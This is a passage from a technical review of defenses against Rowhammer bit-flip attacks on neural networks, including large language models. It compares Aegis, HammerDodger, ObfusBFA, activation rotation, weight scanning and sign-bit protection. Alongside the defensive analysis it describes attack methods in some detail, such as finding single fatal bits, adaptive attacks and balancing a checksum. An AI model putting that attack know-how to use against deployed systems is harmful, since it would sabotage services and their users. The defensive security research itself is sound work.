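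### What Aegis achieved, and its cost

Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-32 and VGG-16 on four datasets using at most 50 bit flips, as in their tests of binarized networks. The table shows success rates averaged over the eight combinations of network and dataset. In the last three rows, the attacker knows about the exits.

| Attack | No defense | Fixed early exits | Aegis | Aegis, lowest to highest |
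|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 38% | 17% | 10–36% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 26% | 10% | 0.3–20% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 53% | 22% | 16–34% |
| Adaptive TBT | – | 72% | 41% | 27–58% |
| Adaptive TA-LBF | – | 93% | 31% | 10–61% |
| Adaptive ProFlip | – | 75% | 37% | 26–44% |

The highest TBT figure, 36% on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, is well above the 20% of inputs that should reach the last layer. The trigger patch covers almost a tenth of the image, so it probably fools some internal classifiers without any flipped bits.

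Two headline claims in the Aegis paper are more favorable than these results. The first is that TA-LBF succeeds less than 4% of the time with about as many flips as the original attack used, but with 50 flips that held in only two of the eight cases. The second is that ProFlip needs 35 times as many flips to succeed as often as before. The nearest detailed result is for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where ProFlip succeeded 58.3% of the time against Aegis with 500 flips and 100% of the time against the alternatives with far fewer. A 58.3% success rate is still high, but 500 chosen flips is about 20 times DeepHammer's flip budget.

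Aegis also helped against real Rowhammer flips on a PC. With ten flips, TBT succeeded 77.8% of the time on an ordinary ResNet-32 and 2.0% of the time on one with Aegis. Progressive bit search, which Aegis was not designed to stop, needed 2 to 38 times as many flips with Aegis.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The extra classifiers increased VGG-16 from 58.3 to 65.6 MB and ResNet-32 from 1.9 to 6.1 MB. Because most inputs stop early, inference on two small boards took 46% to 59% of the original time; it is unusual for a defense to speed up inference. The defender needs training data, but training the internal classifiers was 3.2 to 8.2 times faster than training the whole model.

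### Attackers who know about the exits

The adaptive versions of TBT and TA-LBF choose flips that minimize the total loss over all the exits:

total = loss at the last layer + Σ (loss at each internal classifier)

The loss at an exit is small when that exit assigns the target input to the attacker's chosen class and classifies other inputs correctly. Aegis uses its exits about equally often, so minimizing the total loss across exits is close to minimizing the average loss over Aegis's random choices of exit. Minimizing the average loss is the natural response to any random defense, and here it roughly doubled TBT's success rate and tripled TA-LBF's.

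It didn't restore the original success rates because the attacker has to spread the flips over many exits. TBT changes ten weights in the last layer, so doing the same at 15 exits means changing 150 weights, and 50 flips can reach only a third of them. When the exits are fixed, the attacker can concentrate the flips on the exits used most often.

Random exits can't protect the first layers, since every input passes through them. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a version of ProFlip that flips bits only in the first three hidden layers. It succeeded 41% of the time on average, slightly more than the unrestricted adaptive version, and beat that version in six of the eight cases. They still consider it ineffective, partly because it lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 28 points. An operator would probably notice a 28-point drop, but could easily miss a 6-point drop without labeled images.

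A success rate per answer may also understate the danger, because each attempt draws a new exit. At a 31% chance each, three independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. But the attempts may not be independent, because some pictures may fool nearly every exit and others almost none. An operator could run each input several times and take the majority answer, though that would use up the time saved by early exits.

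### Shuffling the channels

HammerDodger reorders the weights in memory without changing the calculation. The order of the channels in a hidden layer doesn't affect the result, provided the next layer uses the same order. Suppose three channels a, b and c have activations 2, 0 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 1, 4 and −2. The sum is 2 + 0 − 10 = −8. If the software stores the channels in the order c, a, b and reorders the multipliers to −2, 1 and 4, the sum is still −8. But a flip planned for the third position now hits a weight of b instead of c.

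Researchers at Northeastern University propose shuffling the weights about once a second, because an attacker needs dozens of seconds to place a victim's memory page over a weak cell. The software also shuffles the weights as it loads them from disk, so their original order never appears in memory. The method needs no retraining and doesn't change clean accuracy.

If a layer's n channels are shuffled, an attacker who wants to hit one particular channel has a 1 in n chance of guessing its position, even though the channels have n! possible orders. If the input and output channels are both shuffled, with 64 of each, the chance of hitting a particular weight is 1 in 4,096. In the last layer, the order of the classes has to stay fixed, so a flip planned for one class's weights still lands among that class's weights, though at a different input. TBT and TA-LBF both attack this layer, and HammerDodger's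 tests included neither attack.

Shuffling also moves whole weights, so a flip planned for a top bit still hits a top bit and does more harm than a truly random flip. In the tests, average accuracy stayed high after shuffling, but it dropped sharply with some shuffles. RREC, another defense that Yan and colleagues use for comparison, addresses this by randomly rotating the bits within the weights.

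HammerDodger also uses a monitor to catch attacks that still succeed. Before deployment, the defender records the intact model's raw class scores for 20 reference images. After each batch of 128 ordinary inputs, the software runs one of these images and measures how much its scores differ from the recorded ones. If the average difference over all 20 images exceeds a threshold, the software reloads the model from disk.

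| Model | Shuffle | Monitor, one image | Reload | Loss of throughput without reloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2.4 ms | 0.4 ms | 26 ms | 0.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 4.7 ms | 0.6 ms | 37 ms | 0.8% |
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 14.4 ms | 1.6 ms | 210 ms | 1.4% |

Researchers at Northeastern University generated 20 sets of flips per model, each able to reduce the model to guessing, and replayed them on 4,000 shuffled versions. With a low enough threshold, all three models kept their accuracy almost unchanged. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models often needed a reload after one to three flips, so the flips can still do damage after shuffling. Frequent reloads reduced the ImageNet model's throughput by less than 10% and the smaller models' throughput by more.

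At the measured speeds, checking all 20 images takes about one second for ResNet-20 and half a minute for the ImageNet model. Like other checks on a model's behavior, the monitor is likely to miss a targeted attack.

*DeepShuffle* (Luo, Rakin and colleagues) uses channel shuffling against a different kind of attacker, one who shares an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) with the victim. This attacker's circuits draw bursts of power that corrupt weights on their way from memory to the chip. The attacker doesn't know the model and learns by trial which moments matter, so the attack works only if the weights arrive in the same order each time. Shuffling changes that order and adds about 3% to inference time. Zhou and colleagues swap rows inside DRAM, likewise aiming to make a planned attack no better than random flips.

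### Dummy operations that shift the weights

ObfusBFA moves critical bits by inserting dummy operations that have no effect. Yan and colleagues first rank the weights by gradient to find the most vulnerable ones. They then insert dummy operations, always next to the vulnerable parts and with a lower probability elsewhere. They search the altered model again for vulnerable bits and repeat the process if any are at an address on the original list.

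The dummy operations in the model itself are either layers that pass on their input unchanged or neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

Adding dummy neurons shifts the addresses of the weights. Suppose the last layer stores 256 weights per class, one class after another. The sixteenth weight of the third class is at position 2 × 256 + 16 = 528. With three dummy neurons in the layer before, each class has 259 weights, and the same weight moves to 2 × 259 + 16 = 534. A bit flip planned for position 528 now changes the third class's tenth weight instead. Dummy neurons in earlier layers shift the whole last layer to later addresses.

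A single flip in a dummy neuron is harmless because the neuron's other weights are still zero. A dummy layer is more vulnerable because its weights are ones and zeros. In the 8-bit format, flipping the top bit of a zero changes it to about −1, which subtracts one channel's entire activation from another. Yan and colleagues say that no flip hit the inserted weights in their tests, but an attacker who could find a dummy layer might well target it.

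| Attack | Flips | Without defense | With ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive bit search, accuracy | 10–30 | 0.1–20% | 76–84% |
| T-BFA, success rate | 3–20 | 99.7–100% | 0.1–21% |
| TBT, success rate | 97–147 | 77–100% | 0–8% |
| TA-LBF, success rate | 9–19 | 100% | 0–2.7% |

The ranges cover five classifiers. Accuracy under progressive bit search stayed within three percentage points of its original value. The defense had almost no effect on clean accuracy and increased the running time of a ResNet-20 by 6.6%.

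For program code, the dummy operations are instructions that do nothing except shift the instructions after them, including the conditional jumps that decide which code runs next. Yan and colleagues reversed all 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a library for matrix calculations, one at a time. Only 85 of the reversals lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. Flips at those 85 jumps cut accuracy from 91.7% to 31.2% on average. After dummy instructions shifted the code, flips at the old addresses left accuracy unchanged. Building a new library takes less than a second.

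Their adaptive attacker knows the method but not the random numbers, and flips every bit within a certain distance of each planned one (3 to 11 places for the weights). The untargeted attack lowered accuracy by at most about nine points, and no targeted attack succeeded more than 22.9% of the time. In the code tests, a similar attacker caused more crashes and timeouts but no loss of accuracy.

This test is too easy on the defense to support much confidence in it. Adding three dummy channels to a convolutional layer with 64 input channels and 3 × 3 filters inserts 1,728 weights, which moves every later layer far beyond the attacker's 11 places. In nine of the 15 targeted tests, the success rate was identical at every distance, which suggests that the extra flips weren't reaching the weights that mattered. A better-informed attacker would work out which shifts are likely and aim at those.

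### Secrecy, speed and the number of flips

Each of the three defenses depends on keeping something different out of the attacker's reach. Aegis needs random numbers that the attacker cannot predict. It draws new ones for every input, so learning an old draw does not help the attacker. An attacker could still try to disable the draw by flipping a bit in the code that performs it.

ObfusBFA needs the altered layout to stay secret. An intruder who controls a GPU's page tables could read it directly. Yan and colleagues suggest generating a new layout about every ten minutes because, they say, Rowhammer attacks take hours, but elsewhere they say flipping bits takes dozens of seconds. At 100 seconds per flip, an attacker who had learned the layout could make six flips in ten minutes, and T-BFA needed only three on ResNet-32. More frequent changes seem practical, since each takes under a second.

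HammerDodger is designed to work even if the attacker can find the critical bits immediately after every shuffle, on the assumption that the attacker can't move them over weak cells within a second. But if the shuffled weights return to the same memory pages, the attacker could leave the pages where they are and wait for a shuffle to bring a critical weight to a weak cell. At odds of 1 in 4,096 and one shuffle per second, the wait for one particular weight would average a little over an hour, and it would be shorter if any of several weights would do. Damaged weights also keep their flips when they move, so the harm builds up until the monitor triggers a reload. Writing each shuffled copy to new pages would make this attack much harder.

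All of these schemes also assume that misplaced flips do little harm, which is reasonable only for quantized weights and small numbers of flips. Shuffling whole floating-point weights would barely help, because a flip aimed at one weight's top exponent bit would hit the same bit of another weight. HammerDodger's designers advise against using floating-point models where security matters. They also expect at most one flip per memory page, or 68 in total for an 8-bit ResNet-20, but GPUThor's densest results exceed that limit.

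An attacker can average over random layouts, as the adaptive attacks on Aegis average over exits, and look for positions where a flip does harm in most layouts rather than the most harmful bit in one. The first layer, where flips did so much damage to the VGG16 that Rakin and colleagues attacked, is an obvious target. In ResNet-20 it has only 432 weights, and because HammerDodger can't reorder the three color channels of the input, a flip there can land on only 16 different weights. The HammerDodger experiments replayed flips chosen for the unshuffled model, and the ObfusBFA experiments only widened the area around such flips, so neither measured how well an averaging attacker would do.

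## Which defenses work for large language models?

Researchers have so far tested most defenses on image classifiers of tens of megabytes or less, while a large language model can fill a whole graphics card's memory. At that size, some defenses become too slow or too resource-intensive, and a single well-chosen flip can ruin the model. Error-correcting memory still repairs lone flips. Among software methods, rotating the activations has the best test results. Eight language models that broke after at most 18 chosen flips without it withstood at least 78 with it. An operator can also check all the weights regularly, but how often depends heavily on the speed of the checking code.

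### What changes with size

An 8-bit ResNet-18 takes up about 12 MB. A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB in 8 bits, about 6,000 times as much, and 140 GB in a 16-bit format. Any defense that reads, copies or hashes every weight therefore has thousands of times more data to process. Binarization and robust training, which need the training data, are mostly impractical.

Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, which has a much wider exponent range than FP16. A weight of 0.01 has the exponent bits 01111000, and flipping the top one multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁶. The largest number BF16 can represent is only about 100 times larger, so the calculation is likely to overflow and return an error instead of text. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, and it is 0 in nearly every weight, so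 even a random flip has about a 6% chance of causing this.

Language models also have a few channels (positions in the list of activations that one layer passes to the next) with far larger values than the rest. In one layer of the small model OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found a channel with activations of about 6, while most others stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The activation multiplies any error in the weight, so the same flip causes an error about 30 times as large in that channel. They also found one fatal flip in each of three 8-bit models. All three flips hit weights in channels that ranked in the top 0.3% of their layer by peak activation, and in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B the channel ranked first. The Qwen flip raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 6 to 428,000.

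### One flip among billions

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) searched seven language models for single bit flips that would break them. Their search ignores any flip that pushes a weight outside the range of values already in its layer, which rules out the huge changes caused by flipping a high exponent bit. If a layer's largest weight is 0.5, a flip of a lower exponent bit that turns 0.01 into 0.16 is allowed. The search multiplies the largest permitted change in each weight by the weight's gradient, then tests the 100 highest-scoring candidates. For a model with 14 billion weights, this took 18 minutes on one GPU.

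The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25%, and a bit counts as fatal if flipping it alone brought accuracy below that level.

| Model | BF16, before and after one flip | Fatal bits found | 8-bit weights, before and after one flip | Fatal bits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 53 | 48% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 15 | 71% → 0% | 2 |
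| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 8 | 63% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 38 | 67% → 5% | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% → 0% | 52 | 69% → 0% | 2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% → 0% | 22 | 64% → 4%, after five flips | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 40 | 79% → 8% | 2 |

The 52 fatal bits found in Llama-3.1-8B are about one in 2.5 billion. This is a minimum, because the search tested only 100 candidates and excluded conspicuous flips. The 8-bit format helped, but less than it does for classifiers. Language models described as 8-bit usually keep their biases and normalization weights in floating point. Guo and colleagues found that one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test when the search could flip only the 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when it could also flip the floating-point values.

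Protecting the most sensitive part of the model didn't stop the attack. Many of Llama's fatal bits were in one weight matrix in layer 1, but when the search excluded that matrix, it still found 18 fatal bits, most of them in the matching matrix of layer 0. Flips chosen using MMLU also lowered accuracy on other tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 32%.

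The flips were simulated, and they are stealthy only in that a check on the range of the weights would miss them. A model that scores 0% on questions where guessing would score 25% is probably not producing usable answers, so its users would notice.

A month later, Yan and colleagues (not the group behind ObfusBFA) reported single-flip attacks on models stored as .gguf files, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers. One flip cut the accuracy of a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights from 73.5% to 0%. Their scan keeps the 0.01% of bits with the highest estimated effect, narrows these to about 1,000, and ends with 15 bits to attack. They chose the 0.01% cutoff themselves, so it doesn't measure how many bits are fatal. They say attention and output layers are the most sensitive, but in their results, flips in the feed-forward layers left the lowest average accuracy,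 18%. That agrees better with SBFA, whose fatal bits in Llama were mostly in feed-forward layers.

This preprint's results need independent confirmation. Its description of the experiments mentions units of 500 flips, so it is unclear which results come from a single flip. It also reports that the attack worked at 464 accesses per second. If those accesses are row openings, only 15 to 30 would occur between two refreshes, but flipping a bit in DRAM takes thousands.

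Many scattered flips seem to do less damage to a larger model. In the same study, 5,000 flips left the 1.5-billion-weight model at 4.8% accuracy and a 70-billion-weight model at 58.4%. But size gave no protection against a single chosen flip in the SBFA tests, where Qwen3-14B had more known fatal bits in BF16 than Qwen3-4B.

Single-flip attacks make Rowhammer much easier to use, because the attacker has to match only one weak memory cell to one target bit. At the densities GPUThor measured, a gigabyte of memory would contain one to six 4,096-byte pages with a weak cell that is in the right place and flips in the right direction. GPUs often manage memory in larger pages, which gives the attacker fewer pages to choose from, but having dozens of fatal bits to target partly makes up for this. SECDED ECC corrects every isolated flip, so turning it on would stop these attacks in the form tested.

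### Guarding the exponent bits

Protecting the exponent bits of a floating-point model can prevent the largest jumps in its weights, even without ECC. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2025) combines this protection with fine-tuning that teaches the model to correct itself. With one flipped bit, the method reduced the accuracy loss of BERT, an older language model, by 9.27 points on a test of classifying film reviews. The fine-tuning would be expensive for a model hundreds of times larger.

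Some protection is possible without training. If every weight in a layer has an absolute value below 2, the top exponent bit of each weight is 0. Software could force that bit to 0 before each multiplication, which would undo any flip there without extra storage. This wouldn't stop an attacker who flips lower exponent bits, as SBFA does.

### Sharing a critical weight's work

In transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models, some neurons contribute almost nothing because their activations stay close to zero on ordinary inputs. In *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2024), the defender overwrites the weights that multiply these activations and uses those weights' positions to carry part of a critical weight's contribution.

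Suppose a neuron receives the activations 3, 0 and 2 through the weights 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. Its sum is 1.2 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.8. The defender "forgets" the middle connection, copies the critical weight 0.4 into its place, and sends half of the first activation through each copy:

1.5 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8

The sum hasn't changed, but a flip that lowers the first weight by 0.5 now reduces the sum by 0.75 instead of 1.5. The gradient search now ranks the third weight highest because its activation of 2 is the largest. Lowering that weight by 0.5 reduces the sum by 1.0, so the attacker's best option does two-thirds as much damage as before. NeuroPots instead raises activations to lure the attacker toward decoys.

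The defender repeats this for each critical weight, recomputing the gradients each time, and keeps the list of rewired connections in secure storage. The model doesn't need retraining. Attackers, including one who knew the full list, needed 1.6 to 4 times as many flips to reduce accuracy by more than 10%. The lower end of that range probably matters more to a defender. Rewiring 15% of the weights in each layer increased inference time by up to 4.5% and storage by up to 9.3%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

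Nazari and colleagues tested image transformers and a text classifier with 334 million weights, which are small by current standards. Liu and Chen later tried the method on eight language models with up to about 14 billion weights, and the results were much worse. Every model still broke within 46 flips, and on the four models they timed, generating a token took 51% to 221% longer. The method slows the models down because the rewired connections are scattered, and GPUs perform the calculation quickly only when it is regular. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Liu and Chen rewired only 0.05% of the connections, which limits the protection. They also note that the method has no optimized GPU code, so a better implementation might reduce the slowdown.

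### Rotating the activations

Liu and Chen remove the outlier channels instead. Their method, Rotated Robustness, rotates the activations entering a layer and rotates the stored weights to match. If X holds the activations, W the weights, and Q is an orthogonal matrix (one for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix), then

XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

so the layer's output is the same as before. The defender computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. Only XQ has to be computed during inference.

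With two channels, a suitable Q has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2, which is strictly a reflection. For example, an outlier activation of 6 could sit next to an ordinary one of 0.2, with weights 0.1 and 0.3.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 6 | 0.2 | |
| Original weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66 |
| Rotated activations | (6 + 0.2)/√2 = 4.38 | (6 − 0.2)/√2 = 4.10 | |
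| Rotated weights | (0.1 + 0.3)/√2 = 0.28 | (0.1 − 0.3)/√2 = −0.14 | 1.24 − 0.58 = 0.66 |

A flip that changes the first weight by 0.5 shifts the original output by 3.0 and the rotated one by about 2.2. The benefit grows with the number of channels. The method first mixes channels in pairs, then mixes the pairs with each other, and so on. Each level doubles the number of channels that share an outlier and divides its size in each channel by √2. After 12 levels, an activation of 6 is spread over 4,096 channels at about 0.09 each, and the same flip adds an error of about 0.05. Liu and Chen don't claim that the largest activation always shrinks, since the other channels mix in too. To save time, they apply the most levels only to the channels with the highest peaks on sample text.

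The rotation is mathematically exact, but the defender has to round the rotated weights to 8 bits again, so the protected model can differ slightly from the original.

In the main test, Liu and Chen used progressive bit search to attack each protected model directly. They counted a model as broken when its perplexity passed 100, while intact models scored far below that. They included QuaRot, an existing method that rotates activations to make models easier to quantize, though it was not designed as a defense. The overheads in the table come from four models on an H200, a data center GPU.

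| Defense | Flips that broke the models | Extra storage | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | – | – | – |
| Forget-and-Rewire | up to 46 | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR | up to 100 | 0.05% | 2% to 5% | −1% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40, 43, 80; five models survived 100 | 0.02% to 0.1% | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79, 99; six models survived 100 | 0.1% to 0.6% | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |

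The two rotations protected the five larger models about equally well. An operator who uses a rotation-based quantizer may therefore already have much of this protection. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B protected by Rotated Robustness answered 71.5% of questions correctly on part of MMLU, close to its score without flips.

Results were similar for random flips. When 0.03% of all bits flipped, which is several times GPUThor's highest density, the unprotected Qwen2.5-7B broke in 3.4% of 1,000 trials. Neither rotation failed on any of the four models tested. RADAR failed every time because its repair sets every group of 512 weights it flags to zero, and at this rate about one group in seven contains a flipped top bit.

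### An attacker who knows the rotation

Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the rotation and wants to reproduce one of the known fatal flips. In the two-channel example, changing the first original weight by 0.5 is the same as changing both rotated weights by 0.35. With 4,096 channels, the attacker has to make a tiny change to nearly every weight that feeds the neuron. This took 12,197 bit changes in 4,095 weights on Llama-2-7B, and 1,906 and 6,133 bit changes on the other two models. Against RADAR, the same attacker needed two flips, one to do the damage and one to balance the checksum.

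The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported more than 17,000 flips for an attack of this kind and treated that as the number needed to break the model. The revised version notes that this number isn't a minimum for all attacks, and an attacker who knows the defense would not try to rebuild the old flip. On OPT-125M, rebuilding it took 1,906 changes, while the ordinary search broke the rotated model with 79. The search did less damage, with a perplexity of 139 after 100 flips compared with about 2,900 for the rebuilt flip, but still enough to serve an attacker. A search designed for rotated models might need fewer than 79 changes.

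The protection covers only 8-bit weights in the model's main matrix multiplications. The tests excluded flips in the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the normalization weights, the scale factors and the stored description of the rotation itself. An attacker could flip bits in any of these, and the SBFA results on leftover floating-point weights suggest that some would be effective targets. Rotation probably wouldn't protect a floating-point model either, because if a flip turns a weight into 655, even an activation of 0.09 produces an error of about 60. Liu and Chen also measured only general damage, so it's unknown whether rotation hinders an attacker who wants a particular answer to a particular prompt.

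### How often can a server check 70 gigabytes?

Checking all the weights also covers the parts of a model that rotation leaves out, so the main question is how long a check takes. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 GB, which fits in the 141 GB of memory on an H200 GPU. The H200 can read up to 4.8 terabytes per second, so the reading alone takes at least about 15 milliseconds.

Scanning the weights before every token slows generation too much. The GPU reads all the weights once to generate the next token for a batch of users, and a scan reads them all again. In Liu and Chen's measurements, RADAR's checksum more than doubled the time per token on the two largest models they timed. Reading a prompt took only 4% to 5% longer, because one pass over the weights handled 2,048 tokens from each of eight prompts.

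In their timings on Qwen2.5-7B, one check of about 6.5 GB added 40 to 44 milliseconds. That is roughly 150 GB per second, or 3% of the memory bandwidth. RADAR's masked and interleaved sums take more work than a plain hash, and a carefully written checker could be much faster, so the table gives both figures for the 70 GB model.

| Time between scans | Share of memory bandwidth, at best | Share of GPU time at RADAR's measured speed | Average time a flip goes unnoticed | Longest time |
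|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.5% | 47% | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 0.15% | 4.7% | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 0.02% | 0.8% | 30 seconds | 1 minute |

Scanning every minute adds little overhead even with slow code, but scanning every second is practical only if the code reads memory at much closer to full speed. A 16-bit version of the model doubles the amount of data to read, but in practice it needs two cards, and each would scan only its own half.

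If an attack needs 13 flips at tens of seconds each, one scan per minute should find the first flips long before the last one happens. If a single flip is enough to ruin the model, scanning can only limit how long the damage lasts. At 30 tokens per second, each user would receive about 900 bad tokens on average before a once-a-minute scan found the flip, and about 15 with a scan every second. The server could also hold back text until the next scan had passed, but in a conversation users would tolerate a delay of up to a second, not a minute. The design by Qi and colleagues checks weights in hardware as they arrive from memory, which avoids reading them a second time for a scan, but current GPUs have no circuits for this.

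Repair has to be quick as well. Reloading 70 GB of weights from a disk that reads 7 GB per second takes ten seconds. If the checker keeps a separate signature for each megabyte of weights, it can locate the damage, and the server needs to reload only that megabyte. The signatures would take up about 560 KB at eight bytes each. *LM-Fix* (2025), a detection and repair system for language models, reports recovery more than 100 times as fast as reloading the whole model. The system also covers errors in caches and in arithmetic, which a scan of the stored weights can't find.

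After restoring the weights, the server should also discard everything it generated since the last clean scan, along with the intermediate results in the KV cache. A language model bases each new token on the text it has already produced, so errors in that text can affect later output even after the weights are correct.

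## How have attackers got around defenses by changing what they flip?

Many defenses assume that the attacker uses gradients to find a few 8-bit weights to corrupt. Decoys attract this search, HASHTAG hashes the layers it tends to hit, and RADAR checks the bits it tends to flip. Several attacks don't fit this assumption. One picks weights by size alone. Others leave the weights intact and flip bits in the program's code, or in the few numbers that a quantized model keeps in a more precise format. Most of these targets are small, so protecting them takes little time or memory once the defender knows about them.

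### Picking weights by size

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv) introduces Deep Neural Lesion, an attack that flips the sign bits of the largest weights in a network's first layers. The attacker has to read and change the weights but never runs the model, so the attack needs no data or gradients.

Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight θ turns it into −θ, a change of 2θ. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the extra loss depends mainly on the curvature h:

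½ × h × (2θ)² = 2hθ²

If h is similar for all the weights in a layer, flipping a weight of 0.5 does 25 times as much harm as flipping one of 0.1. The position of the weight matters too. The classifier ShuffleNetV2 has its largest weights in its late layers, and flipping the five largest reduced its accuracy by only 0.39%. One flip chosen from the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. (These percentages are shares of the original accuracy.)

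The paper's headline result is that two flips cut ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 99.8%, from 80.4% to about 0.2%. This used a stronger variant of the attack, which runs the model once on random input and uses the resulting gradients along with the sizes of the weights. Without gradients, two flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6.6%. For eight flips, the paper reports a loss of 99.7% in one table and 40.8% in another. It also labels the same ResNet-50 figures as 8-bit results in one place and full-precision results in another. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps whatever its size, so the argument for choosing large weights doesn't apply to 8-bit models.

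With ten flips, the attack still took more than 60% of the accuracy of 43 out of 48 ImageNet classifiers, while 100,000 random sign flips often did little. A few models held up better against the version that doesn't use gradients, such as ResNet-152, which lost 32% after ten flips, and ConvNeXt-Base, which lost 28%.

Two flips chosen without gradients also cut Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy on 50 mathematics questions from 78% to 0%. This language model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many subnetworks. The two flips hit two different experts, and Galil and colleagues suggest that the few corrupted tokens spread the damage to later ones through the model's attention layers. The model repeated one sentence over and over, which any user would notice. Two smaller language models were harder to break. One of them, Qwen3-4B, needed 14 flips chosen from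 the whole model, and 30 flips in its first five blocks had almost no effect. An attacker who can't run the model has to guess which layers to search.

### Binarization, coding and weight scaling

A hash of every weight would detect these flips however the attacker chose them. Galil and colleagues examined three defenses that try to limit the damage rather than detect the flips.

Galil and colleagues binarized a ResNet-18 using the RA-BNN training recipe. It lost 12.9% of its accuracy after two flips, 60.7% after three and 96.5% after ten. An ordinary ResNet-18 lost 22.3%, 27.1% and 70.6% after the same numbers of flips. They conclude that binarization alone offers negligible protection. This result is hard to reconcile with the tests by Rakin and colleagues, whose RA-BNN model kept 37.1% accuracy on ImageNet after 5,000 flips. All the weights in a binarized layer have the same size, so an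 attack that ranks weights by size can't choose among them. If the first layer had stayed in a more precise format, as in many binarized networks, the attack would probably have targeted that layer. Galil and colleagues don't report which layers the flips hit, so their result may apply mainly to networks with such a layer.

The redundancy code in DeepNcode makes an attacker flip several bits to turn one valid weight into another. Galil and colleagues point out that an attacker who can observe the decoded values can look for the nearest codeword whose value has the opposite sign. They don't say how many flips this takes, but changing a weight in the 12-bit code takes at least three, so changing the signs of two weights would take at least six. The code makes the attack harder but can't rule it out.

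Weight scaling, proposed by Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, stores each weight multiplied by a constant and divides by the same constant during inference. If the constant is 10, the software stores a weight of 0.3 as 3. An error that adds 0.5 to the stored number then adds only 0.05 to the weight. But a sign flip turns 3 into −3, which becomes −0.3 after division, the same result as without the defense. Galil and colleagues measured the same loss of accuracy with and without scaling.

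### Guarding the top-ranked sign bits

Galil and colleagues propose protecting only the sign bits of the weights they rank highest, either by keeping several copies of each bit and taking a majority vote or by using an error-correcting code. Few sign bits are critical, and copying all of them would take a lot of memory and bandwidth. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost, on average, when progressive bit search made up to ten flips.

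| Model | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% of weights protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Galil and colleagues say that protecting 1% of the weights nullifies the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. In a separate test with 100,000 random sign flips, protecting the largest weights preserved much of the accuracy, while protecting a random 20% of the sign bits hardly helped.

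The protection takes little memory. In ResNet-50, 1% of the weights is about 250,000. Two extra copies of their sign bits take up 63 KB and a list of their positions takes up roughly 780 KB, which together is less than 1% of a 32-bit model. The list and the copies also need safe storage, or an attacker could target them.

It is unclear whether the search in these tests excluded the protected bits. If it didn't, it wasted flips on them, and an adaptive attacker would do more harm. Zhou and colleagues had to protect 24,000 bits of a VGG-11 before an attacker who avoided those bits did no more harm than random flips.

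Guarding only the sign bits leaves a floating-point language model vulnerable to flips in its exponent bits. One chosen flip in a top exponent bit reduced accuracy to 0% in all three language models tested, and one random flip in a top exponent bit reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. Because flipping an exponent bit in a random weight can do this much harm, defenders can't rely on guarding a short list of bits.

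### Flips in compiled code

A compiler such as TVM can turn a neural network into a standalone program that contains both the weights and the instructions for using them. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* demonstrates a Rowhammer attack on DDR4 memory that flips bits in the instructions, which checks on the weights don't detect. The attack needed 1.4 flips on average to reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing. A single flip was enough in 71.1% of the attacks, and three or fewer in 95.6%.

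The attacker needs to know the network's structure but not its weights. Two networks with the same structure compile to much the same instructions, so many harmful bits are in the same place in both. Researchers used this overlap to predict a harmful bit in an unseen program about 70% of the time, compared with 2% for a baseline search.

In the ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10, flipping any one of 12,070 instruction bits can ruin the model. But the instructions take up only about 43 KB, compared with 94 MB for the 23.5 million weights in a 32-bit format, so a program can check its own instructions quickly before every inference. A single flip can still make the program skip that check if it relies on a plain comparison.

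### BITSHIELD

Chen and colleagues designed BITSHIELD to solve this problem. The compiler adds two kinds of check.

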